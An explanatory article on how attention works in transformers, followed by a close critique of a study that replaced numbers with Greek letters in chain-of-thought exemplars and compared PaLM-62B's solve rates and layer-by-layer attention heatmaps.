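# Symbols and structure in chain-of-thought prompts: what layer-by-layer attention shows

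## Few-shot prompts and how attention works

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. In few-shot prompting, the user gives the model a task by writing a prompt with a few worked examples, called exemplars, followed by a new question. The exemplars do not change the network itself. In chain-of-thought prompting, the exemplars also include the intermediate steps from question to answer, and the model then usually writes its own steps before answering.

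Since 2022, researchers have tried to find out which parts of an exemplar matter. One approach is to change one part, such as by replacing the numbers with Greek letters, and compare what happens inside the model with and without the change. Several of these comparisons concern attention, the part of the network that carries information from one word to another. To follow them, readers need to know roughly what a few-shot prompt looks like and what attention computes.

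### A prompt with one exemplar

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight exemplars by hand for arithmetic word problems. One of them, about a boy called Shawn, appears below, slightly shortened and followed by a test question.

| Part of the prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Exemplar: question | Shawn has five toys. At Christmas his mom and dad each give him two more. How many toys does he have now? |
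| Exemplar: chain of thought | Shawn started with 5 toys. Two toys from each parent makes 4 more toys. 5 + 4 = 9. |
| Exemplar: answer | The answer is 9. |
| Test question | A crocodile grows 8 inches in 4 years. At that rate, how much does it grow in 13 years? |

The model has to continue from there. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, gave PaLM, a Google language model, all eight exemplars followed by the crocodile question. PaLM wrote that 8 / 4 is 2 inches a year, multiplied by 13 and gave 26, which is correct. Only the final number counts towards the score in such tests, because there is no reference version of the reasoning to compare with.

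Without its second row, the chain of thought, the exemplar would be an ordinary few-shot example, a question followed by an answer. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models in 2022 solved more than twice as many problems with chains of thought as without them. Wei and colleagues also tested three variants. Exemplars with only an equation before the answer helped little on GSM8K. Exemplars with a row of dots as long as the equation did no better than plain question-and-answer exemplars, so extra room for computation alone does not explain the gain. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. It seems that the steps have to come before the answer and be at least partly in words. These controls don't show how much the particular content of the steps matters, such as whether Shawn starts with 5 toys, 6 or α.

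### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Spacing can change the split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is often a single token with a space in front of it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. PaLM splits numbers into digits, so the 5 in Shawn's exemplar fills one place, while the 15 in another of the eight exemplars, about trees in a grove, fills two. This slightly complicates swapping numbers for letters, since replacing 15 with a single-token letter moves everything after it one place to the left.

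The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Both add their results to the existing vectors, so a vector high in the stack combines the original token's vector with everything the lower layers added. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this design, the transformer, for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Attention by itself has no information about word order, so they added a signal for each position to the token vectors.

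Attention in each layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices and adds its own output. The original transformer had two stacks of six layers, with 8 heads in each layer. PaLM-62B (62 billion parameters) has 64 layers of 32 heads, or 2,048 heads in all.

In models of this kind, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the exemplar's vectors are the same whatever test question follows. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions, so anything the 5 in Shawn's exemplar contributes to the crocodile answer must pass through some attention head. It may get there indirectly, with one head copying information from the 5 to the 9 at the end of the equation and a head in a higher layer reading it from there.

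### One head, worked by hand

A head produces three things from the vectors it receives. From the vector at the current position it makes a query, $q$. From the vector at every visible position $j$ it makes a key, $k_j$, and a value vector, $v_j$. The rest is arithmetic:

$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j w_j\,v_j$$

The score $s_j$ is the dot product of the query and key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. The middle formula, the softmax function, turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. To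 enforce the left-to-right rule, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero.

Suppose an attention head computes its output at the equals sign in 5 + 4 = 9, and we consider only the three tokens before it. The scores and value vectors are invented.

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
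| 5 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) | (6.7, 0) |
| 4 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) | (0, 2.4) |
| + | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The third column adds up to 11.11, and dividing each entry by that total gives the weights. The head's output is (6.7, 2.4). A real value vector often has 64 or 128 entries, but the calculation is the same.

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, while a difference of 1 between two tokens' scores always makes one weight about 2.72 times the other. If α replaces the 5 and the head's score for it is 1 instead of 2, the weights become 0.42 for α, 0.42 for the 4 and 0.16 for the plus sign. The weights for the 4 and the plus sign rise even though their scores have not changed, because the weights always add up to 1. If α's score is 2, as the 5's was, all the weights stay the same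 as before the replacement.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

The attention weights determine where a head reads, and the value vectors determine what it takes from there. Elhage and colleagues call these "completely separable" because one pair of matrices produces the queries and keys, while a different pair produces the values and the form in which the result is added back into the vector. They offer a thought experiment in which one runs a model, records every attention weight, and then runs it again with those weights frozen. The output still depends on which tokens are in the text, because the values do, so two prompts can have the same attention weights and still get different outputs from the same head.

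Measurements on real models show the same effect. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT, an earlier transformer that reads a whole passage at once rather than from left to right. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on commas, full stops and the markers that separate one passage from the next. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of its transformed value vector, over 992 passages from Wikipedia, and found that these tokens contributed little by that measure. For the separator markers, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so a heavily weighted marker tended to have a short vector. The plus sign in the table above is the extreme case, as it receives 9% of the attention and contributes nothing.

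Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, went further. In BERT and two related models, they replaced each head's attention weights with that head's average over many texts, so the weights no longer depended on the input. Scores on six language tasks fell by an average of 8% relative to the unaltered models. That figure can't be assumed to hold for PaLM on arithmetic, because the tasks were of kinds such as sentiment classification and part-of-speech tagging, with a small trained classifier on top, and the better models lost more than the weaker ones. But the result shows that a transformer can treat two inputs differently even when its attention weights are identical for both.

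### What a Greek letter could change

A symbol swap in Shawn's exemplar replaces the 5 with α, the 4 with λ and the 9 with π, so that the equation reads α + λ = π. It makes the matching replacements in the exemplar's question and leaves the test question unchanged. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh ran PaLM-62B on both versions of the prompt and compared the attention weights on the exemplar. They found almost no change in the weights and little change in accuracy on word problems, and inferred that the model presumably works in a similar way in both cases.

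If the weights change, at least one head computes its scores from something that differs between 5 and α. If they stay the same, the heads read from the same places in the same proportions, but the weights don't show what the heads copied from α. Agreement in every layer would be more informative about the copied values than agreement in the first layer alone, because later heads compute their queries and keys from vectors that earlier heads have already written to. A large difference between the copied values could therefore change the scores in many later heads, but it may also change none of them, because each head uses only a small part of the vector.

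Another difficulty is that a head may give a token a high score for different reasons. It may respond to the token's identity. A head that picks out the digit 5, or digits in general, would lose its target when α replaces the digit, unless it treats Greek letters in an equation as a kind of number. Or it may respond to position and always read from, say, the token just before the current one. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads like this even in single-layer models. Swapping symbols doesn't affect such a head as long as the number of tokens stays the same.

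A head may also respond to a token's role, such as being the amount Shawn started with. An experiment in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes this more plausible. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally" because certain heads attend to the earlier "Sally". The researchers did not consider this a useful explanation because it leaves out why those heads attend there, so they traced the attention scores to two preferences, one for names of any kind and one for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the signal marking Sally as the name of an aunt or uncle from only the computation of the scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names instead.

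If attention weights stay the same after a symbol swap, this is evidence against heads that depend on the exact symbol, but it is equally consistent with heads that track position and heads that track role. The difference matters for the claim that a model is sensitive to patterns. Heads that track role would be evidence that the model has some grasp of an exemplar's structure, whereas a head that always attends to the preceding token would produce the same weights on nonsense.

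Separating the two requires a different manipulation, which swaps the positions of tokens without changing the tokens themselves. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) use such swaps to define two pure cases in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. A head acts positionally if its scores stay in place when the tokens move, and symbolically if each score moves with its token. They prove that a head can do both at once only by spreading its weights evenly. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) uses the same definitions. If the 5 and the 4 in Shawn's equation are swapped, a positional head still gives a score of 2 to the first place, which the 4 now occupies, while a symbolic head gives that score to the 5 in its new place. A head that responds to roles fits neither definition neatly, because a token may change roles when it moves.

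## Replacing numbers with Greek letters in the exemplars

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh released the first version of their study in September 2022. They changed one part of the exemplars at a time and counted how many test questions the model still solved. Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh revised the argument in *What makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (2023) but kept most of the numerical results.

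The experiments used four models: PaLM with 62 billion parameters, PaLM with 540 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, which specialises in program code. Most of the detailed results are for PaLM-62B. The order of the exemplars can affect the answers, so the researchers ran each PaLM-62B experiment three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They ran the Codex experiments twice, or only once for some prompts.

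### Symbols, patterns and text in four tasks

The test sets contained 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, 349 questions about dates, 980 about sports and 500 lists of single-digit numbers to sort. In the sports task, the model judges whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible, meaning that the athlete and the activity belong to the same sport. The sorting prompts contain no instruction to sort, so the model has to infer the task from the exemplars.

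Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh divided the exemplars for each task into three components.

| Task | Symbols | Pattern | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Numbers | Equations, such as 5 + 4 = 9 | Other words, such as "toys" or "started with" |
| Dates | Dates and times | A calculation step followed by a step that states the answer | Words that connect the dates |
| Sports | The athlete and the activity | "PERSON is a SPORT player. ACTIVITY is part of SPORT." | Other words, such as "is the following sentence plausible" |
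| Sorting | Numbers | A smaller number, a "less than" sign, a larger number | None |

A pattern is an equation in one task, a sentence template in another and an order of steps in a third, so a finding about patterns in maths may not hold for sports. The components also overlap, since an equation consists largely of symbols. Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are possible. In the 2023 version, they define a pattern as a template present in every exemplar of a task and treat changes to the text as surface-level manipulations.

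In the maths symbol swap, the letters start afresh in every exemplar. In Shawn's exemplar, β stands for the two toys from each parent and λ for the four he gets in all. The letters have no values, so a reader can't check that α + λ = π, or even that λ is twice β. The swap is also slightly incomplete. An exemplar that used to have 21 trees now has "β one trees", and two others keep a "four" and a "5". The test question keeps its numbers, so the model has to calculate with digits after exemplars that use letters.

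### What the swap did to the solve rates

The table shows PaLM-62B's solve rates. Direct prompting uses exemplars with a question and an answer but no reasoning steps. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the improvement over direct prompting that remained after Greek letters replaced the numbers.

| Task | Direct prompting | Normal exemplars | Abstract symbols | Share of gain kept |
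|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 10.11% | 27.37% | 25.70% | 90% |
| Dates | 31.61% | 45.18% | 37.41% | 43% |
| Sports | 71.08% | 93.67% | 92.11% | 93% |
| Sorting | 46.0% | 60.6% | 61.8% | 108% |

On maths, the swap lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh tested such differences with McNemar's test, which takes only the questions that the model solved under exactly one of the two prompts and checks whether they split more unevenly than chance would suggest. For maths the p-value was 0.32, so the test found no reliable difference. This doesn't rule one out, and the Greek prompt scored lower in all three runs, by between 0.8 and 3.1 points.

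The exemplars still need symbols of some kind, though, such as the Greek letters in α + λ = π. When the researchers deleted all the numbers from the maths exemplars and all the dates from the date exemplars, the solve rates fell to about 12% for maths and 30% for dates, roughly the level of direct prompting. They concluded that the exact value and type of the symbols are "mostly immaterial", and they also expected PaLM's attention to look similar whether the prompt used numbers or Greek letters.

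### Where the symbols did matter

The date task fits this conclusion badly. PaLM-62B lost more than half of its gain there (p = 0.0013). Accuracy also fell for the other models, from 65.3% to 56.2% for PaLM-540B and from 69.2% to 54.1% for Codex, which scored 51.3% with direct prompting. GPT-3 dropped from 56.7% to 35%, below its 44.2% with direct prompting.

One likely reason is that the swap removed more information here than in maths. In maths, different numbers became different letters, but here every date became the word DATE, so an exemplar that asks for the date 24 hours later uses DATE for both today and the answer. It no longer shows that the two dates differ, or how to write a date. When the researchers instead moved the dates past the year 3000, PaLM-62B still solved 44.5% of the problems, even though one of these exemplars included the nonexistent date 31 April. The particular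 dates seem to matter little as long as they are recognisable and distinct.

The sports figure in the table comes from exemplars in which the word ACTIVITY replaced the activity but the athlete's name stayed, a milder change than the label suggests. Replacing the name with PERSON gave 85.9%, a clear drop, and replacing the sport gave 64.59%, below direct prompting. With placeholders for all three, PaLM-62B solved 52.96%, close to the 50% or so expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's explanation is that the model can copy the athlete and the activity from the test question even if the exemplars have placeholders, but it has to recall the sport, which isn't in the question. After exemplars with an abstract sport, PaLM wrote that Norman Powell "is a SPORT1 player", that committing a blocking foul belongs to SPORT2, and that the sentence was therefore implausible.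 With PERSON or ACTIVITY in the exemplars instead, it correctly identified the sport as basketball.

In sorting, exemplars with larger numbers, such as 11 < 23 < 34, raised the solve rate from 60.6% to 80.0%. In their slides, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh note that after the normal exemplars the model tends to count from 1 to 9. This makes sense, because a sorted list like 1 < 2 < 3 also looks like counting, whereas 11 < 23 < 34 does not. The size of the effect is uncertain, as the three runs gave 91.2%, 66.4% and 86.8%. The sorting results are shaky in general. The main table reports 61.8% for Greek letters, but the three individual runs were all lower and averaged 57.2%.

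The maths results give some evidence that the type of symbol in the exemplars affects the model's output. After the swap, Madaan and colleagues found Greek letters in 12.91% of PaLM-62B's maths outputs, although the test questions contained none. The model therefore sometimes copied the type of symbol used in the exemplars. It still reached the right answer in 36.5% of these cases, a higher rate than for the task as a whole, perhaps because these questions were easier.

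Codex also seems to have been more sensitive than PaLM. In the appendix of the 2022 paper, its maths score falls from 65.6% with normal exemplars to 56.5% with Greek letters. But the appendix table probably has the rows for Greek letters and decimals (such as 5.5 toys) reversed, at least for PaLM-62B. It gives PaLM-62B 28.2% with Greek letters and 25.7% with decimals, while the main table has these two scores the other way round, and the scores for the individual runs agree with the main table. The 2023 version repeats the mismatch. If the rows are also reversed for Codex, it scored 66.2% with Greek letters and 56.5% with decimals. Either way, one of the two changes lowered Codex's score by about nine points, though the runs varied a lot (the standard deviation was 6.4 points).

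Putting decimals in the exemplars didn't help PaLM-62B solve questions with decimals either. Of the 124 test questions that contained a decimal, the model solved 26 whichever exemplars it was given, 18 only with the normal exemplars, and 6 only with the decimal ones. Negative and large numbers in the exemplars made almost no difference to the overall score.

The claim about symbols applies only to the exemplars, because the model was still sensitive to numbers in the test question. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh took 25 questions that PaLM-62B had answered correctly and made the numbers larger, so that a woman's ducks laid 863 eggs a day instead of 16. Accuracy fell from 100% to 12%. PaLM-540B scored only 16%, and even with a calculator for the final sums, the score was no higher than 30%.

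### Do the same questions come out right?

Two prompts can have the same solve rate while the model solves different questions with each. To measure this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh describe scores above 0.4 as moderate and above 0.6 as substantial.

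For normal and Greek exemplars in maths, kappa was 0.48. Suppose that it compares whether each answer was right or wrong. With solve rates of 27.37% and 25.70%, both answers would be right by chance on about 7% of the questions and both wrong on about 54%, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.61. A kappa of 0.48 then implies that the two prompts had the same result on about 80% of the questions. PaLM-62B would have solved roughly 16% of the questions with both prompts, 11% only with numbers and 9% only with letters.

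With letters, the model thus failed about two in five of the questions it had solved with numbers, and solved nearly as many that it had failed with numbers. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the letters, because reordering the exemplars would also change some answers, and the tables have no kappa for two orderings of the same prompt. As a partial comparison, the answers with decimal exemplars had a kappa of 0.67 with the answers from the normal exemplars, which suggests that Greek letters changed the answers more than decimals did.

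The researchers report moderate to substantial agreement for the symbol changes on all four tasks, but their tables contain exceptions. Kappa was only 0.23 for sorting with Greek letters and 0.26 for sports with invented athletes and activities. Kappa also doesn't always separate the prompts as expected. In maths, the answers from direct prompting and normal exemplars hardly agreed (0.10), as one would expect if reasoning steps change how the model arrives at an answer. In sorting, kappa for the same comparison was 0.70, so the answers with normal exemplars were much closer to those with no reasoning than to those with Greek letters.

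### Changing the equations and the words

The argument that changing the symbols makes little difference depends partly on a comparison with the other components. The table shows PaLM-62B's maths scores when the researchers changed the pattern or the text in the chain of thought.

| Change to the chain of thought | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.37% |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 4 = 7 | 24.39% |
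| No equations | 21.46% |
| Equations only | 10.01% |
| Different people and objects from the exemplar's question | 16.60% |
| Correct reasoning about an unrelated problem | 2.98% |

Equations alone scored almost exactly the same as direct prompting. With these prompts, the model multiplied 8 by 13 on the crocodile question and answered 104 instead of 26. Asked how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have, it added up the animals and answered 17. With normal exemplars, it first wrote that dogs and cats have four legs each and birds have two, and then correctly answered 48.

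PaLM-62B kept about two thirds of its gain without the equations, which is less damage than the researchers suggest when they write that the absence of patterns "could be catastrophic". That description fits Codex better, as its score fell from 65.6% to 33.3%.

Using wrong equations in the exemplars lowered the score by only three points. It is not entirely clear how wrong these exemplars were. In the slides by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, the correct final answer follows the wrong equation, but in an illustration in the 2023 paper, the answer repeats the error.

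False statements had a much larger effect on the sports questions. With exemplars that called Jamal Murray a soccer player and placed "being perfect from the line" in soccer, PaLM-62B solved 46.02% of them, down from 93.67% and slightly worse than guessing. Wrong date calculations in the exemplars made almost no difference on the date questions (44.84%).

Word order and style also mattered. Shuffling the words of the reasoning cut the maths score to between 11% and 17%, depending on the method. Rewriting the reasoning in the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") left maths at 23.22% but reduced sports to 68.26%, below direct prompting. Madaan and colleagues also rewrote the exemplars for Codex in the passive voice, which lowered its maths score by 12.6 points. Greek letters lowered it by less, even on the less favourable reading of the appendix table.

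### Showing what the task is, or how to solve it

Madaan and colleagues suggest from these results that exemplars mainly remind the model what the task is and do little to teach it how to solve it. The Greek exemplars can't teach addition because they contain no sums that could be worked out, yet PaLM-62B's arithmetic was nearly as good with them. On this account, wrong sums did little harm because the task was still recognisable. In sports, false facts hide the task, which is to compare the athlete's sport with that of the activity. Larger numbers help with sorting because they make the task clearer.

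They also credit the reasoning steps with getting the model to write down knowledge the question leaves out, such as how many legs a bird has or which sport an athlete plays.

If this account is right, shorter exemplars should work as long as they still show the task. The researchers cut the sports reasoning down to lines like "Jamal Murray → basketball" and shortened the date exemplars similarly. PaLM-62B's score rose from 45.2% to 51.3% on dates and by about one point on sports. They found no systematic way to shorten the maths reasoning, so they used other problems with shorter solutions. This raised PaLM's score slightly and lowered Codex's by three points.

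Other work from the same period found similar results. Madaan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Min and colleagues, in which models did nearly as well when the exemplars had random labels, meaning answers chosen without regard to the question. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that the importance of correct labels depends on the task, as it did here for maths and sports. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, 2023) found that exemplars with invalid reasoning retained over 80 to 90% of the performance of valid ones. The reasoning's relevance to the question and the correct order of its steps mattered more. PaLM's 2.98% after correct but unrelated reasoning is consistent with the finding about relevance.

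The distinction between what the task is and how to do it is less sharp than the argument needs, however. In maths, direct prompting already shows the task, because the exemplars are word problems followed by numerical answers, yet PaLM-62B solved only 10% that way. The reasoning steps must therefore add something else, most likely a cue to write out the quantities and calculate in stages. That is a very general method, and replacing the numbers with Greek letters leaves it intact. The argument is most convincing for sorting, where the model could mistake the task. The result for unrelated reasoning is the hardest to reconcile with the argument. The questions and final answers in those exemplars still showed the task, but PaLM-62B did much worse than with no reasoning at all, so it must have been taking something from the exemplars about how to proceed.

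## Comparing PaLM's attention layer by layer

Solve rates and kappa compare only the answers, and two prompts could lead to the same answers in different ways. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh therefore also compared PaLM's attention, which they expected to be similar whether the exemplars contain numbers or Greek letters. They tested this only on PaLM-62B because they could use GPT-3 and Codex only through an API, which gave them no access to the attention weights.

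A maths prompt is about 500 tokens long, and PaLM's output adds about 56 more on average. Each head computes a weight from each token to every earlier one. With 64 layers of 32 heads, that is roughly 300 million weights per test question, so the researchers needed a way to reduce them to something they could plot.

### From 300 million weights to one score per token

The researchers kept only the attention weights that lead from the new material (the test question, PaLM's chain of thought and its answer) back to the exemplars. For each token in the new material, they kept the ten largest weights and set the rest to zero. Most attention weights are tiny, and the researchers worried that recording all of them would add noise and produce spurious patterns.

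Next, they took the largest weight that each exemplar token received from any token in the new material, and averaged this maximum over the test questions. They call the result the attention importance of the exemplar token:

$$I_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{s}\,a^{(j)}_{st}$$

Here $t$ is a token in the exemplars, $s$ runs over the tokens in the new material, $N$ is the number of test questions, and $a^{(j)}_{st}$ is the attention weight from $s$ to $t$ on question $j$. The table shows the calculation for one head and one token, the 5 in Shawn's equation, using invented weights and only three tokens of new material per question.

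| Test question | Weights on the 5 | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the crocodile grow? | 0.30, 0.12, 0 | 0.30 |
| How many legs do the animals have? | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 |

The importance of the 5 is 0.20, the average of 0.30 and 0.10. The zero in the first row stands for a weight that was not among the ten largest.

Taking the maximum makes some sense because the 5 may matter at only one moment, such as when PaLM writes an equals sign. If the new material has 100 tokens and only one attends to the 5, with a weight of 0.30, the maximum is 0.30 but the average is 0.003, which would be too small to see in a plot.

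The cut to ten weights removes almost nothing from a head that concentrates on a few tokens. But a head that spreads its attention almost evenly over 500 tokens gives each about 0.002, so the cut discards 98% of its attention. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh say they took the idea from nucleus sampling, which chooses a model's next word from the likelier candidates. Nucleus sampling, however, keeps as many candidates as it takes to reach a set total probability, so it would keep far more than ten when the weights are this even.

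The formula describes a single head, but the plots show averages over the heads of a layer, or over all heads and layers. The appendix doesn't say whether the researchers averaged before or after taking the maximum, and the order can make a large difference. Suppose one head gives the 5 a weight of 0.6 from the word "inches", another gives it 0.6 from the word "years", and all their other weights on the 5 are zero. The average of the two maxima is 0.6. Averaging the heads first gives the 5 a weight of 0.3 from each word, so the maximum is 0.3.

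### Near-identical heatmaps

The main plots are heatmaps made of coloured strips, where a brighter colour means a higher score. Each pair shows the exemplars with normal symbols on top and abstract symbols below. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh made these comparisons for maths, dates, sports and sorting, using one randomly chosen test question from each task.

In all four tasks, the two strips looked nearly the same. The captions call the attention "near identical", and the appendix text calls the scores "identical" across layers. According to the captions, a model given exemplars is "relatively indifferent to the exact symbols" but responds to patterns. The researchers also noticed that the strips were brighter at the right-hand end, so exemplar tokens closer to the test question received more attention.

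For one maths question, about a candle that melts by 2 centimetres an hour and burns from 1 pm to 5 pm, the researchers coloured the words of the exemplars by their scores in the lowest layer. PaLM answered correctly with both prompts, and similar words stood out in both.

The evidence covers less of the model than "across layers" suggests. The heatmaps in the 2023 version show layers 0, 15 and 31. PaLM's 64 layers are numbered 0 to 63, so all three are in the lower half of the model. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh may have inspected more layers than they printed, and the strips in the main text of the 2022 version average over all 64. But an average can't show whether each layer stayed the same.

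In layer 0, much of the agreement is unavoidable because the heads work with token vectors to which no other head has added anything yet. The test question and the words around the exemplars' symbols are the same in both prompts, so the attention score from "inches" in the crocodile question to "toys" in Shawn's exemplar can change only with the distance between them. (PaLM uses rotary position embeddings, according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, so its scores depend on distance.) Digits make up only about a quarter of the normal maths exemplars, so most of the two strips would look alike in this layer even if the heads treated digits and Greek letters quite differently. However, a large change in the symbols' weights would rescale all the others, since the weights must add up to 1.

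The plots for layers 15 and 31 are better evidence because, by those layers, the vectors of the surrounding words can contain information copied from the symbols. A difference between 5 and α has therefore had many chances to spread to them.

The date task weakens the researchers' inference from similar heatmaps that PaLM works in a similar way with both prompts. Its strips also looked nearly identical, even though replacing the dates with the word DATE removed more than half of PaLM-62B's gain from chains of thought. The replacement may have lowered accuracy without changing the attention weights, perhaps by changing what the heads copied, or it may have changed the weights in a way that the heatmaps were too coarse to show. PaLM may also have handled the one sampled question equally well with both prompts. The strips matched in the sorting task too, even though the two prompts often led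 to correct answers on different questions.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh write, in outlining their method, that if PaLM performs similarly with two prompts, its attention is also comparable. This is informative only if attention also differs when performance differs. The date task was the clearest chance among the symbol swaps to see such a difference, but the heatmaps didn't show one.

### How attention divides between text and patterns

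For maths, the researchers also added up the attention by type of token and calculated the shares that went to patterns, which here include the symbols, and to text. The 2023 version contains the numbers used in the plot, which are the only numerical comparison of the two prompts' attention. The table gives the patterns' share, and the rest went to text.

| Layer | Normal exemplars | Greek letters |
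|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| 7 | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| 15 | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| 23 | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| 31 | 64.3% | 64.5% |

Swapping in Greek letters changed the share of patterns by at most two percentage points in any layer. The share varies much more between layers, and it follows the same course for both prompts, with a dip in layer 23 and a peak in layer 31. This result is more solid than the heatmaps because it doesn't depend on judging colours by eye, but it is also much coarser. If, after the swap, PaLM attended to the 9 in Shawn's equation instead of the 5, the share would stay the same.

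Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh describe the split in two ways. In the body of the appendix, they write that the model pays "approximately equal attention to both" text and patterns, and take this as support for the view that the two contribute equally to the success of chain-of-thought prompting. In the caption, they write that patterns receive "slightly higher attention across most of the layers", and take this to imply that models rely more on patterns. The caption fits the numbers better, because patterns received more attention than text in four of the five layers, and 1.8 times as much in layer 31. The caption refers to layer 31 as the topmost layer, but it is only the highest one plotted and lies halfway up the model.

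It is also unclear what an equal split would mean, because there is much more text than patterns. Equations make up only around 15% of the tokens in the eight maths exemplars. If the shares refer to total attention, 56% for the patterns means that a pattern token received roughly three to seven times as much attention as a text token, depending on whether numbers outside the equations also count as patterns. If the researchers instead averaged over the tokens of each type first, the ratio is only about 1.3. The appendix uses the term "attention mass", which suggests totals, but it doesn't give the calculation.

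On either reading, the shares don't measure how much the text and the patterns contribute to the answers. The solve rates suggest that the two contribute unequally, since maths exemplars without equations kept about two thirds of the gain and exemplars with only equations kept none.

### Two heads for past and future

Besides averages, the appendix describes two individual heads, both in layer 45. With the date exemplars, head 16 tended to favour words that the researchers associate with the past, such as "would" and "yesterday", while head 18 tended to favour words for the future, such as "will". The plotted scores for these heads are averages over 100 questions, a much better basis than the single question behind each heatmap. The researchers present the heads as examples of a wider finding that PaLM consistently uses certain heads for certain kinds of content.

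The labels are based on very few words. In the six date exemplars, "would", "yesterday" and "will" occur twice each. Both instances of "would" refer to later dates, as when one exemplar introduces tomorrow's date with the words "which would be", so Head 16 may be responding to something other than the past, such as a verb just before a calculated date.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh searched for these heads by hand, in a model with 2,048 heads. Even if only one head in 500 favoured such a small group of words by accident, a search of the whole model would turn up about four. To rule out such an accident, one could test the same heads on new texts with many past and future verbs, or switch them off and see whether PaLM makes more mistakes with dates. The researchers did neither, and leave a detailed analysis of the heads to future work.

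These two heads could also have helped answer the question about symbols. The date exemplars with abstract symbols replace every date with DATE but keep "would", "yesterday" and "will", so one could check whether the heads still favour these words. The appendix shows the heads only with the normal exemplars.

### Changes that leave the averages the same

A head's attention can change a lot without affecting its importance scores, because each score uses a maximum and so doesn't depend on how many tokens attend. Suppose that with normal exemplars, fifty tokens of the new material each give the 5 a weight of 0.30, and that after the swap only one token gives α this weight while the other forty-nine give it none. The score is 0.30 in both cases.

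Averaging over heads can hide further changes. Suppose one head gives the 5 a score of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. If, after the swap, the first head gives α 0.2 and the second gives it 0.8, the average is 0.5 in both cases. The change could still affect the answer, because each head copies different information and passes it on in a different form.

Small groups of heads also have little weight in a large average. Suppose that ten heads change as much as they possibly can, from a score of 0 for some token to a score of 1. The average over all heads then rises by

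$$\frac{10}{2048}\approx 0.005$$

The colour scales of the printed heatmaps start at 0 and end between 0.6 and 0.9. On a scale that ends at 0.8, a rise of 0.005 is less than one hundredth of the range, which is too small to see.

The plots of single layers are more sensitive. A complete change in one of a layer's 32 heads moves the layer's average by about 0.03, which is still hard to see. Ten such heads in the same layer would move it by 0.31, which would be obvious. If the ten heads were in ten different layers, each layer's plot would change by only about 0.03.

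Whether ten heads could matter depends on what they do. In the Aunt Sally example, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated the name because certain heads attended to it, and most of the other heads may not have contributed. An average weights every head equally, whether or not its output affects the answer.

PaLM uses multi-query attention (*Transformer models*), which makes isolated changes somewhat less likely. All the heads in a layer share the same keys and value vectors and differ only in their queries, so if α has a different key from the 5, all 32 heads receive that key. Their weights may still change by very different amounts, because each head compares the key with its own query.

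The heatmaps are evidence against a general change. If most heads had attended to the numbers because they were numbers, and had ignored Greek letters in the same places, the strips for layers 15 and 31 should have looked different. A few heads could still depend on the exact symbols.

### No comparison with altered patterns

According to the captions, the model is indifferent to the exact symbols but sensitive to patterns. The heatmaps are relevant only to the first claim. The further attention analysis in Appendix F.3 of the 2022 paper again compares only the normal exemplars with those that have abstract symbols. One of its captions mentions "different counterfactual prompts", but the text makes clear that the lower strip always shows the abstract symbols. For the sensitivity to patterns, the caption refers readers to another section, which reports solve rates.

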